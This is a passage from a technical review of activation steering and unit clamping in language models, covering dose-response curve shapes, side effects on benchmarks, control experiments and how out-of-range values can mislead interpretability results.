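The probability of "river" rises at first and then falls, although the steering favours it throughout. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. That average climbs as probability moves to tokens with a high M, and in this example it passes the M of "river" at a strength of about 1.7. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability. The theorem also shows that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. A researcher who tracks a single word could therefore wrongly conclude that the steering has stopped working when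 another word for the same concept has replaced the tracked one.

### The S-curve and its threshold

The probability of the whole concept never falls in this model. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. In the example, this rate stays between 2.1 and 3, so the log-odds follow nearly a straight line and the probability follows an S-curve. For a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, the probability tends to zero at both ends. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it in their text as returning to its unsteered value, but their theorem gives zero.)

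Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach an S-curve from different assumptions. They treat the model's answer as a belief about which concept applies, with log-odds of

am + b + γN^(1−κ)

Here m is the steering strength, b is the model's initial leaning, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constants a, γ and κ come from fitting the formula to data. The effects of steering and examples add up, so a prompt with more examples needs less steering to make the behaviour more likely than not.

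The main tests of the formula used Llama 3.1 8B, which was asked yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a narcissist. For results not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. However, the S-curve held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went to 0.5, even after long prompts full of examples.

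Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such strengths push the model outside the region where it represents the concept linearly. The large-dose limit offers a more specific explanation, which is that the model's output no longer depends on the question. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so such a model will match the persona half the time on average, whichever answer it favours.

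The threshold can also lie beyond the strengths that give coherent output. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B choose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, five of which were typical of extraverts. Steering changed the mix of statements it chose. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength tried, and beyond a strength of 0.4 the model wrote gibberish. In the formula above, the description may have shifted the log-odds too far for steering to reverse them while the output stayed coherent.

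### What steering costs

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the general damage by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In the simplified model, a small strength α raises it by approximately

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The increase in cross-entropy has no linear term in α because the trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. In the example with "bridge" and "river", a strength of 0.1 raises the concept's probability from 10 to 12.1 per cent and the cross-entropy by 0.002 nats. Doubling the strength roughly doubles the gain in probability, bringing it to 14.5 per cent, but roughly quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, to 0.009 nats. Weaker interventions therefore produce a larger gain in probability for each nat of added cross-entropy.

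Clamping a unit to c changes it wherever its natural activation differs from c, so no setting is completely harmless. If all tokens were equally sensitive, the average harm would be proportional to (c − ā)² + Var(a), where ā is the unit's average activation. The curve would still be U-shaped, but its lowest point would be at ā and would be above zero. Real networks don't always follow this pattern. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, clamping to zero did less harm than clamping to the average.

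The quadratic term also depends on the direction of the push. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly the loss for an intended behaviour curves along different directions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing the most sharply curved part of a steering vector shortened the vector by less than 3 per cent in typical settings but cut its curvature to about a quarter of the original value (the median over 36 conditions). Steering along the sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition. A small part of a vector can thus cause much of the harm, and someone who clamps a unit cannot remove such a part from the unit's output vector.

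### Tests on eleven language models

None of these theorems about shape covers attention, later layers or normalisation, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and steered at early, middle and late layers.

For single tokens, they plotted the eight most probable at a strength of 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. This supports the theorem for tokens that steering eventually promotes, but tokens chosen this way are not a fair sample of a vocabulary. The simplified model predicts that the tokens with the most extreme M will win, which was true in the last layer but generally not in middle layers. The large-dose limit accounts for this, since a transformer's final ranking depends on how the last step decodes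 the steering vector.

For whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength. A second model judged whether each completion expressed the concept, and any related word was enough, even in nonsense. The curves were mostly S-shaped, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as only partially verified. The exceptions include:

- **Early layers:** the curves were more erratic, and the tokens that won at high strengths often had nothing to do with the concept.
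- **Difficult concepts:** lying gave less regular curves than joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- **Punctuation:** at some strengths, a full stop or hyphen became the most probable token and the text degenerated.
- **A dip in the middle:** some curves rose, fell and rose again. For "evil" in a small Gemma model, the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction removed most of the early rise.

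The last correction is reasonable, but the researchers made it after seeing a curve that disagreed with the theory. A fairer test would apply equally strict instructions to the curves that already agreed.

Cross-entropy gave the clearest results. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around zero in every model and levelled off at large strengths. The simplified model predicts the U shape but not the levelling off, because its cross-entropy keeps growing. The tested models level off because normalisation keeps their logits bounded.

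Other ways of measuring the effect give curves of different shapes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that automated scores for expressing a trait rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined for most personas, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This can be consistent with the S-curves, because a judge that accepts any related word can keep giving the top score to text that a stricter judge would reject. In Frising and Balcells's task, the number of extraverted statements changed in uneven steps, as expected when logits change smoothly but each answer must be one of a few fixed options.

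| Quantity measured | Simplified model | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Rises and then falls, except for the most extreme tokens | The same for most of the tokens tracked |
| Probability of a concept | S-curve | Mostly an S-curve, with dips and irregular cases |
| Cross-entropy | Quadratic near zero, then keeps growing | U-shaped near zero, then levels off |
| Score for expressing a trait | Not covered | Often an upside-down U |
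| Choice between fixed options | Not covered | Steps |

### A ReLU network without normalisation

Without normalisation, the far end of the curve looks quite different, because every logit eventually becomes a straight line in c. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this fact in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to show that multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually keeps it within a single region. The same holds for the layers after a clamp. As c grows, h′ + cw moves along a straight line, which can cross only finitely many boundaries, so it eventually stays within one region.

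Logits with different slopes move apart without limit, so the network's confidence in its top answer approaches 100 per cent. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every input under a mild condition on the weights. They note that the result does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, but a clamp has no such limit.

Without a normalisation layer, clamping A to c in the small network gives a logit difference of 4c − 2. The difference is 6 at the natural activation of 2, 38 at a clamp of 10 and 398 at 100, which makes "bridge" practically certain. With normalisation, the probability of "bridge" never exceeds 86 per cent. Near-certainty at an extreme value is therefore weak evidence about a unit in a plain ReLU network, because almost any clamp would produce it at a sufficiently extreme value.

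### Reading the far end of the curve

When a clamp is applied at every position of a Pre-LN transformer, the output at extreme values provides no information beyond what is already in the weights. A researcher can compute it as U·N(w) without running the model on any text. Geva and colleagues used the same kind of decoding to find neurons that promote software words. If clamping a bridge neuron to an enormous value makes the model output "bridge", this confirms that the neuron's output vector points towards that word. The extremes of Davies's curves for the dog and California neurons may partly be readouts of those neurons' output vectors.

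The calculation is a good check on the code. If the logits at a very large value do not approach U·N(w), the clamp may be missing some positions or acting in the wrong place, or the model may normalise its layers' outputs.

Clamping a unit to an extreme value can be misleading about what it does if it normally acts through later layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes a signal that layer 6 turns into the word "bridge". The neuron promotes "bridge" at ordinary values, but at extreme values only its own output vector determines the output, and that vector may decode to something unrelated. This would explain why steering early layers so often produced irrelevant tokens. Extreme values are equally uninformative about neurons that ordinarily affect the output by changing how much normalisation shrinks everything else.

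Identical outputs across many prompts at extreme values do not show that a unit has the same role in many contexts, because any unit, even one chosen at random, produces them in the limit. To find where this regime begins, one can compare the logits on unrelated prompts at each value. Once they nearly coincide, larger values add nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend stopping the search before that point, then choosing the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping cross-entropy below a set threshold. This rule is sensible for controlling a model, but the slope of the curve within the natural range is more informative about how the model normally uses the unit, because there the later layers still receive the rest of the residual stream at close to its usual size.

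## Measuring the effect and running the controls

Before plotting a dose-response curve, a researcher has to decide what to measure at each clamped value. One metric is rarely enough, because the same clamp can make a model mention a concept more often, leave its answer to a direct question unchanged, and ruin its arithmetic.

### What to record at each dose

For prompts with a one-word answer, the most sensitive measure is the logit of the answer the unit should promote minus the logit of an alternative. If those are the only two candidates, a clamp that raises this difference from −6 to −4 raises the probability of the promoted answer only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, which is easy to overlook. Probability is still worth recording, because the logit difference ignores every other token. If the clamp makes a third token almost certain, the model is unlikely to write either answer, whatever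 the difference between their logits.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered language models away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right, and measured the effect in two ways. Each of their 300 questions stated the user's opinion and offered two answers. They calculated the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer, which equals the logit difference, and counted how often the model preferred the agreeing answer. One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, chose option A 93 per cent of the time, so they asked every question with the options in both orders.

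Answer labels can also mislead. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the standardised effect of steering on the preferred answer was 4.94 with the original labels and about zero with the labels reversed. A logit difference between "A" and "B" may therefore partly measure a push towards the letter itself.

Short answers also don't always predict what a model writes at length. In one example from Kelkar and colleagues, steering made Gemma politely disagree with a user's philosophy in its reply but didn't change its choice between the two printed options. A researcher should also sample longer replies at each dose and count how many express the concept. Counting them usually requires a word list or a second model as judge, and either can be wrong. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters and found that it agreed with them too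 poorly to rely on. Its macro-F1 was 0.562, where 1 is perfect.

Fluency and repetition need separate measures. Perplexity is a common measure of fluency, but a repetitive loop can have a low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. One of the vectors tested by Kelkar and colleagues produced such a loop, "the truth that is the truth". The share of distinct tokens in a reply catches these loops. Counting replies that never end also helps. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared 288 sets of three replies and had to drop 12 sets because at least one reply was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B. Dropping them makes the remaining scores comparable, but it also removes some of the worst damage from the averages, so the results should include the number dropped.

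When comparing two units or methods, researchers can adjust the strength of each intervention until the model's replies are equally coherent, then compare the effects. Otherwise, one could appear more effective only because it was applied more strongly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which each method has a coherence score of 80.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published a few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, was an early attempt to measure side effects. The researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, each with factors from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. At each factor they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and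 5 and dropped sharply outside those limits.

Within the band, the researchers tested the model on BBQ, a benchmark for nine kinds of social bias. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 per cent. The features' labels, which were based on the texts that activate them, were a poor guide to their effects on the output.

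Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Anthropic estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question, and testing 29 features on nine kinds of bias makes 261 comparisons. If no feature had any effect, about 13 comparisons would still pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level. Steering in random directions by the same amount would show how much the age-bias score moves under steering of that size, whatever the direction.

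O'Brien and colleagues used an unrelated feature for a similar purpose. Clamping their refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more harmful requests, as intended, but also lowered its scores on ordinary tests. The table gives percentages. The refusal rates are for Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Clamped value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
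|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The researchers found no refusals in the benchmarks, so refusals do not explain the clamped model's lower scores. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the unmodified model did.

To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy. This also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than clamping the refusal feature did. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. These results suggest that clamping features to high values reduces this model's accuracy even when the feature has nothing to do with safety. The evidence would be stronger with more than one comparison feature. The philosophy feature also came from the same refused request as the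 refusal feature, so the two may be somewhat related.

The damage also depended heavily on the clamp value, so the results for 12 alone would overstate how much using these features harms performance. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues clamped the refusal feature and a second one to 4 on prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8 to 13.0 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.

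*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures a wider range of side effects, including those on language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. It finds that they generally grow along with the intended effect as steering gets stronger. No steering method balanced the intended effect against the side effects better than a written instruction did on either of the two models tested.

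A model that still passes a few benchmarks may have lost other abilities. Raj chose steering strengths that appeared to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, including MMLU. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, which Raj had not used to choose them, fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, measured on many more tokens, rose by 6.6 per cent on average. Testing at least one task that was not used to choose the steering strength is therefore useful.

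### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects to detect compensation by later layers. These effects can also differ because of the final normalisation. For example, in the small network with the tokens "road" and "bridge", the stream is normally (1, 7), with a root mean square of 5, so the logit difference is 6/5 = 1.20. Suppose the network also contains a neuron E that normally has zero activation and adds its activation times (1, 1) to the stream.

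Clamping E to 10 moves the stream to (11, 17). The two numbers still differ by 6, but their root mean square is now 14.3, so the logit difference falls to 0.42 and the probability of "bridge" falls from 77 to 60 per cent. The neuron has made the output less certain without favouring either token. One can separate this effect from the direct effect by freezing the scale, that is, dividing the clamped stream by the root mean square from the untouched run.

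| Clamp | Logit difference with the scale free | Logit difference with the scale frozen at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| E at 10 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| A at 10 | 1.69 | 7.60 |

The total effect of a clamp is the change in the column where the scale is free to vary, and the direct effect is the change in the column where the scale is frozen. For E, the total effect is −0.78 and the direct effect is zero. For A, the direct effect is 6.40, but normalisation reduces the total effect to 0.49.

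Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used this method to explain neurons that behave much like E. A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small have large output weights but barely change any particular logit. Earlier researchers had called them entropy neurons because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output (how evenly the probabilities spread over the tokens) more than raising other neurons' activations did.

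For each neuron, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the calculation with the normalisation scale frozen at its original value. In symbols, if x is the final stream, x′ is the stream after the intervention, s(x) is the scale and L is the loss, then

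total effect = average of | L(x′/s(x′)) − L(x/s(x)) |

direct effect = average of | L(x′/s(x)) − L(x/s(x)) |

The full version also includes LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. These neurons write almost entirely to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to very small changes in the logits, so they mainly increase the norm of the residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales down all the logits.

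The strongest of the six, neuron 2,378 in the last layer, also affects predictions on ordinary text. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about the next token, and this neuron reduces that confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they capped the neuron's activation during the copy at its average over the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 per cent. In general, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

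A researcher who clamped such a neuron high and tracked only the probability of "bridge" on prompts about bridges could wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses that token. Freezing the scale or measuring the probabilities of other leading tokens would correct the mistake.

The same approach works for other routes through the network. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the general frequency of each token, and isolated this effect by holding the logits constant along a direction that represents token frequency. For a unit in an earlier layer, measuring the direct effect also requires fixing the outputs of all later layers, which rules out self-repair. The direct and total effects are both worth plotting at each dose. With everything else frozen, the direct effect on the logits changes linearly with the clamped value, while the total effect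 levels off at very large doses.

### What each control rules out

Controls test whether the result depends on the particular unit, its sign and the chosen prompts.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random unit from the same layer, at the same dose | Clamping any unit that far would have the same effect | Equal activations can be unequal doses |
| A random direction of equal length | Any push of that length would do | Most random directions have little to do with what the network computes |
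| An unrelated feature | Any meaningful feature would do | It is hard to be sure that a feature is unrelated |
| The opposite sign | The measure rises under any disturbance | Some units may work in only one direction |
| Held-out prompts | The result is due to luck or to the prompts used for tuning | They are usually of the same kind as the tuning prompts |

For the random unit, the "same dose" should mean an added vector of the same length. Comparing the two units at the same multiple of their respective maximum activations is also useful.

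Random directions sometimes provide a very clear control. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports how often Llama 3.1 8B refused 100 benchmark prompts at four doses. With directions learned from examples of refusal, the rate rose from about 27 per cent at the lowest dose to about 95 per cent at the two highest. With a random direction, it stayed between 16 and 18 per cent, so a push of the same nominal size was clearly not enough to cause the increase.

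A random direction can also change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Kelkar and colleagues tested ten random vectors at the same strength as their vectors for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge. In Gemma, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy logit by only 0.15 on average, and the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. In Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average and varied widely, so the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of the role vectors' apparent effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. A single random vector would not have shown this, because the result depends so much on which vector the researcher draws.

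A random direction can also be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a random vector will usually have little overlap with the directions the network uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a vector for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, compared with −0.32 to 0.09 for four others. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three vectors with meaningful structure scored between 0.61 and 0.67. If the random vector had been the only control, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the task.

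Luo and colleagues therefore match vectors by how much they disturb the model instead of by length. They scale the vectors so that they all change the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same average amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At equal KL divergence, their vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B changed the logit difference by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did.

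Luo and colleagues also tested a stricter control. The original vector is the average difference between the activations on paired examples, and the control swaps the two members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed their significance threshold. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.80, and a quarter of the 320 had a similarity above 0.5. A shuffled vector can therefore have a large effect simply because it is nearly a copy of the vector being tested. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the test.

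Reversing the vector's sign is the easiest control to run. In one experiment, this changed the logit difference by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the original vector's effect. Raj found less regular results in open-ended replies from four models, where a blinded judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
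| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

For hallucination, pushing the activations in either direction made the score worse by about the same amount. If Raj had tested only the positive sign, the result would have looked like a modest success. A plausible explanation is that any disturbance makes a model state more falsehoods. If reversing the sign of a clamped SAE feature doesn't reverse its effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the feature's activation is never negative without intervention.

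### A dose-response study with built-in checks

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) combined many of these checks in one experiment. For each of 60 objects, such as a birdhouse, Kwon wrote messages in which the maker wanted recognition and others in which the maker wanted criticism. When the maker wanted recognition, the small model Qwen2.5-3B still offered unrequested feedback in 35 per cent of its replies.

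Kwon then added a vector for the sender's intention at layer 30 of 36. A dose of 1 means the added vector is as long as the average activation vector at that layer.

| Dose | Share of replies that respected the wish | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 1.5 | Excluded as incoherent | |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws 60 items at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the share each time. The intervals for 0 and 1.0 do not overlap, while those for 0 and 0.5 do, though the lower dose may still have had an effect. Because the same items appear at both doses, an interval for the average change per item would be a more sensitive test.

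A coherence check discarded replies that were too short or too repetitive. The check was needed because the measure counts any reply without feedback as a success, which would include gibberish. Kwon also required a "sanity gate", under which steering towards criticism had to produce more feedback than steering towards recognition at the same dose. An earlier vector, from layer 24, failed this gate, and Kwon did not interpret its results. To check the word list used to detect feedback, three people labelled 60 replies without knowing which were steered. The word list's classifications matched their majority verdict on 88 per cent of the replies.

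For the random-direction control, Kwon counted how many of 24 replies contained feedback under each sign of the vector. With the learned vector, 17 replies contained feedback when it pushed towards criticism and 3 when it pushed towards recognition, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions of equal length reached 14, but one reached 13. In a larger Qwen model, the learned vector's difference was 16 and the largest random one was 15. The p-value is 0.02, the lowest possible with 48 random directions, but the margin was a single reply in both models. For a different pair of intentions, wanting support or wanting help, random directions had larger effects than the learned one, and Kwon reported that experiment as a failure.

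The results also depended on reply length, and short replies can make an effect look more lasting than it is. With a limit of 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference fell from 14 to 4, less than the strongest random direction produced, because the small model first offered praise and then drifted back to giving feedback.

It is less clear what the vector represents. When senders explicitly asked for criticism, the same push towards recognition cut the share of replies with feedback from 0.77 to 0.07 in one Qwen model and from 0.80 to 0.12 in another. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 0.68 to 0.42. The simplest explanation for the Qwen results is that the vector suppresses feedback in general. Kwon rejects this because the vector is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the feedback behaviour. That is weak evidence against general suppression, since vectors at right angles can have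 the same effect. In the sycophancy study, the role vectors were nearly at right angles to a vector built specifically for sycophancy, yet on average they achieved 68 per cent of its effect in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen.

### Fixing the dose before the test

The best result in a sweep is partly due to luck, which can bias the estimate substantially. Suppose clamping a unit has no effect, and the model mentions a concept in half of its replies at every clamped value. With 50 replies per value, the measured rates scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest of nine rates will be about 60 per cent on average, so the best value will appear to add about 10 points. A control tested at only one value doesn't get this upward bias, so on average it will look weaker than the unit even if neither has any effect.

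Separate prompts for tuning and testing remove this bias. The full procedure is:

1. Split the prompts into a tuning set and a test set, keeping different versions of the same question together.
2. Write down the rule for choosing the dose, including the minimum acceptable fluency.
3. Run the full sweep on the tuning set, and apply the same rule to the control units.
4. Fix the unit, the layer, the token positions and the dose.
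5. Run the test set once, and report the result even if the effect disappears.

Kelkar and colleagues split their questions in half for this reason, but they repeated the split with several random seeds and combined the chosen doses. As a result, 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions in each split had been used in another split to help set the dose. O'Brien and colleagues used 250 Wild Guard prompts to search for features and clamped values, and also reported refusal rates on Wild Guard, so those rates may be somewhat optimistic. Their tests with multi-turn attacks provide more independent evidence. In those tests, clamping to 12 lowered the average attack success rate from 55.9 to 32.6 per cent.

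Kwon chose the layer and the dose using half of the objects. On the other half, the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 0.70 to 1.00 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.53 to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect does not depend on tuning and testing with the same objects.

Raj gives the clearest measurement of how much of the effect remains on new questions. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the layer by its effect on validation questions. From a fixed grid of doses, Raj kept those for which the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a set budget on all three benchmarks, then chose the one that moved the behaviour furthest in the intended direction. Raj then fixed every choice and tested the 109 distinct settings on new questions. The average gain in the intended behaviour was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones,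 so selection had hardly inflated the gain.

The benchmark results held up less well. With a budget of 1 percentage point, 24 settings had a non-zero dose, and 23 of them still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests. Selection probably explains part of the failure at 1 point, because it favours doses whose damage happened to look small on the first set of questions. The test was also very strict, as Raj acknowledges. If a harmless dose changed 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower end of the interval would typically lie about 1 point below zero, so the dose would fail about half the time.

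Reporting the effect at every strength tested avoids picking a best one, but it requires correcting for the number of tests. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the confidence intervals for steering in both directions at a strength of 4 excluded zero. After a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, the p-values were 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

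A dose taken from the unit's own activations, such as its median where the concept is present, needs no tuning. It is chosen without using the measured effect, so chance variation in the results can't bias the choice. Finding the strongest usable effect still requires testing a range of doses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that effects on personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak at lower doses than effects on other kinds of target, so a dose tuned for one concept may be wrong for another.

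## How an out-of-range value can give the right answer for the wrong reason

A large enough clamped value can affect the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Good controls can therefore show that an effect is real and specific to the clamped unit without showing that the network produces it the same way on ordinary inputs.

### A route that opens at 5

Suppose a network's output is y = a + 4·ReLU(a − 5), and the unit a stays between 0 and 3 on ordinary inputs. The second term is then always zero, so y equals a. Someone who had only seen the network run on ordinary inputs would predict that clamping a to 10 gives an output of 10, but the output is 30.

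| Clamped value of a | Direct contribution | Contribution of the hidden pathway | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A clamp at 4 is out of range but not misleading, since the pathway opens only above 5. The clamp at 6 can mislead. Suppose that other units also add to y, and that the network answers "bridge" when the total exceeds 8. With the other units at zero, clamping a to 6 gives a total of 10 and the answer "bridge", as the researcher expected. Without the hidden pathway, the total would be 6 and the network would give a different answer. A researcher who records only the answer can't tell that it depended on the hidden pathway.

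The pathway can also hide a real effect. If its weight were −4, clamping a to 10 would give −10. The researcher would conclude that the unit suppresses "bridge", although it promotes the word on every ordinary input.

A real network has thousands of such thresholds. If the clamped unit writes the vector w to the residual stream, and a later ReLU neuron reads the stream with weights u, moving the unit from a to c changes that neuron's input by (c − a)(u·w). As c grows, neurons with a positive u·w eventually switch on and those with a negative u·w switch off, whatever the text is about. Normalisation limits how active they become, but at very large values the sign of u·w still largely determines which ones are on.

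### Leaving the natural set one coordinate at a time

Ordinary values can also combine into an unnatural state, as they did for neurons A and B. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

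Grant and colleagues prove more generally that a set of states is closed under such exchanges exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. A set that contains every combination is closed because an exchange can only produce another combination of those values. For the other direction, suppose the set is closed, and pick any combination (t₁, t₂, …) of values that each occur in some natural state. Start from a natural state whose first coordinate is t₁, replace its second coordinate with t₂ from a natural state that has that value, and continue to the last coordinate. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains the final result, which is the chosen combination. If the set is also convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

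Clamping a unit to a value it takes on another input is one of these exchanges. Units in a trained network are usually correlated, so their natural states are unlikely to fill a box. If they don't, some clamps within the natural range will create unnatural states. The theorem does not establish how many clamps do this or how far outside the natural set the resulting states are.

Grant and colleagues therefore measured the shift for three common methods. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they tested mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of inputs, and replacing activation vectors with their SAE reconstructions. They also tested a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace (a set of directions) whose contents a researcher can swap between inputs to change the answer. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how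 far the altered vectors would have to move, on average, to match a set of natural ones. They subtracted a baseline distance between natural vectors.

All three methods moved the vectors away from the natural ones, even mean-difference patching, which changes behaviour accurately. The SAE result matters for clamping because reconstruction alone shifts the vector before anyone has changed a feature, which is another reason to add the SAE's error back. But these distances don't show whether later layers process the altered vectors differently.

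A synthetic experiment suggests the shift can matter. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort points into ten classes, then searched for subspaces with and without a penalty for unnatural states. The penalty cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.043 to 0.024, while the swaps succeeded about as often (98.1 and 97.7 per cent). In a separate test, subspaces learned with the penalty worked better on classes the search had not used.

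### Harmless divergence

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" to mean a departure from the natural states, and regard it as harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). The input (3, 1) gives (2, 4). Adding 10 × (1, 1) changes the input to (13, 11), but the result is still (2, 4). The vector (1, 1) is in the matrix's null space, the set of inputs that the matrix maps to zero, so adding any multiple of it leaves the result unchanged. Lowering a ReLU neuron's pre-activation from −1 to −10 also has no effect, because the neuron outputs zero in both cases.

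In a transformer, a vector in the null space of the next layer's weights can still affect the output, because it increases the norm of the residual stream and normalisation then shrinks everything else.

Divergence can also be harmless when the altered quantity does affect the output. Suppose two quantities usually rise together, so that natural states include (1, 1) and (4, 5). Suppose also that the next layer uses only the sign of the second quantity. Replacing the 5 with a 1 gives (4, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally. The layer treats it the same as (4, 5) because the second number is still positive.

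### Pernicious divergence

Divergence is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it opens a hidden pathway or causes a change that the test does not detect. Their main example is a network with four inputs and three ReLU units:

- r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

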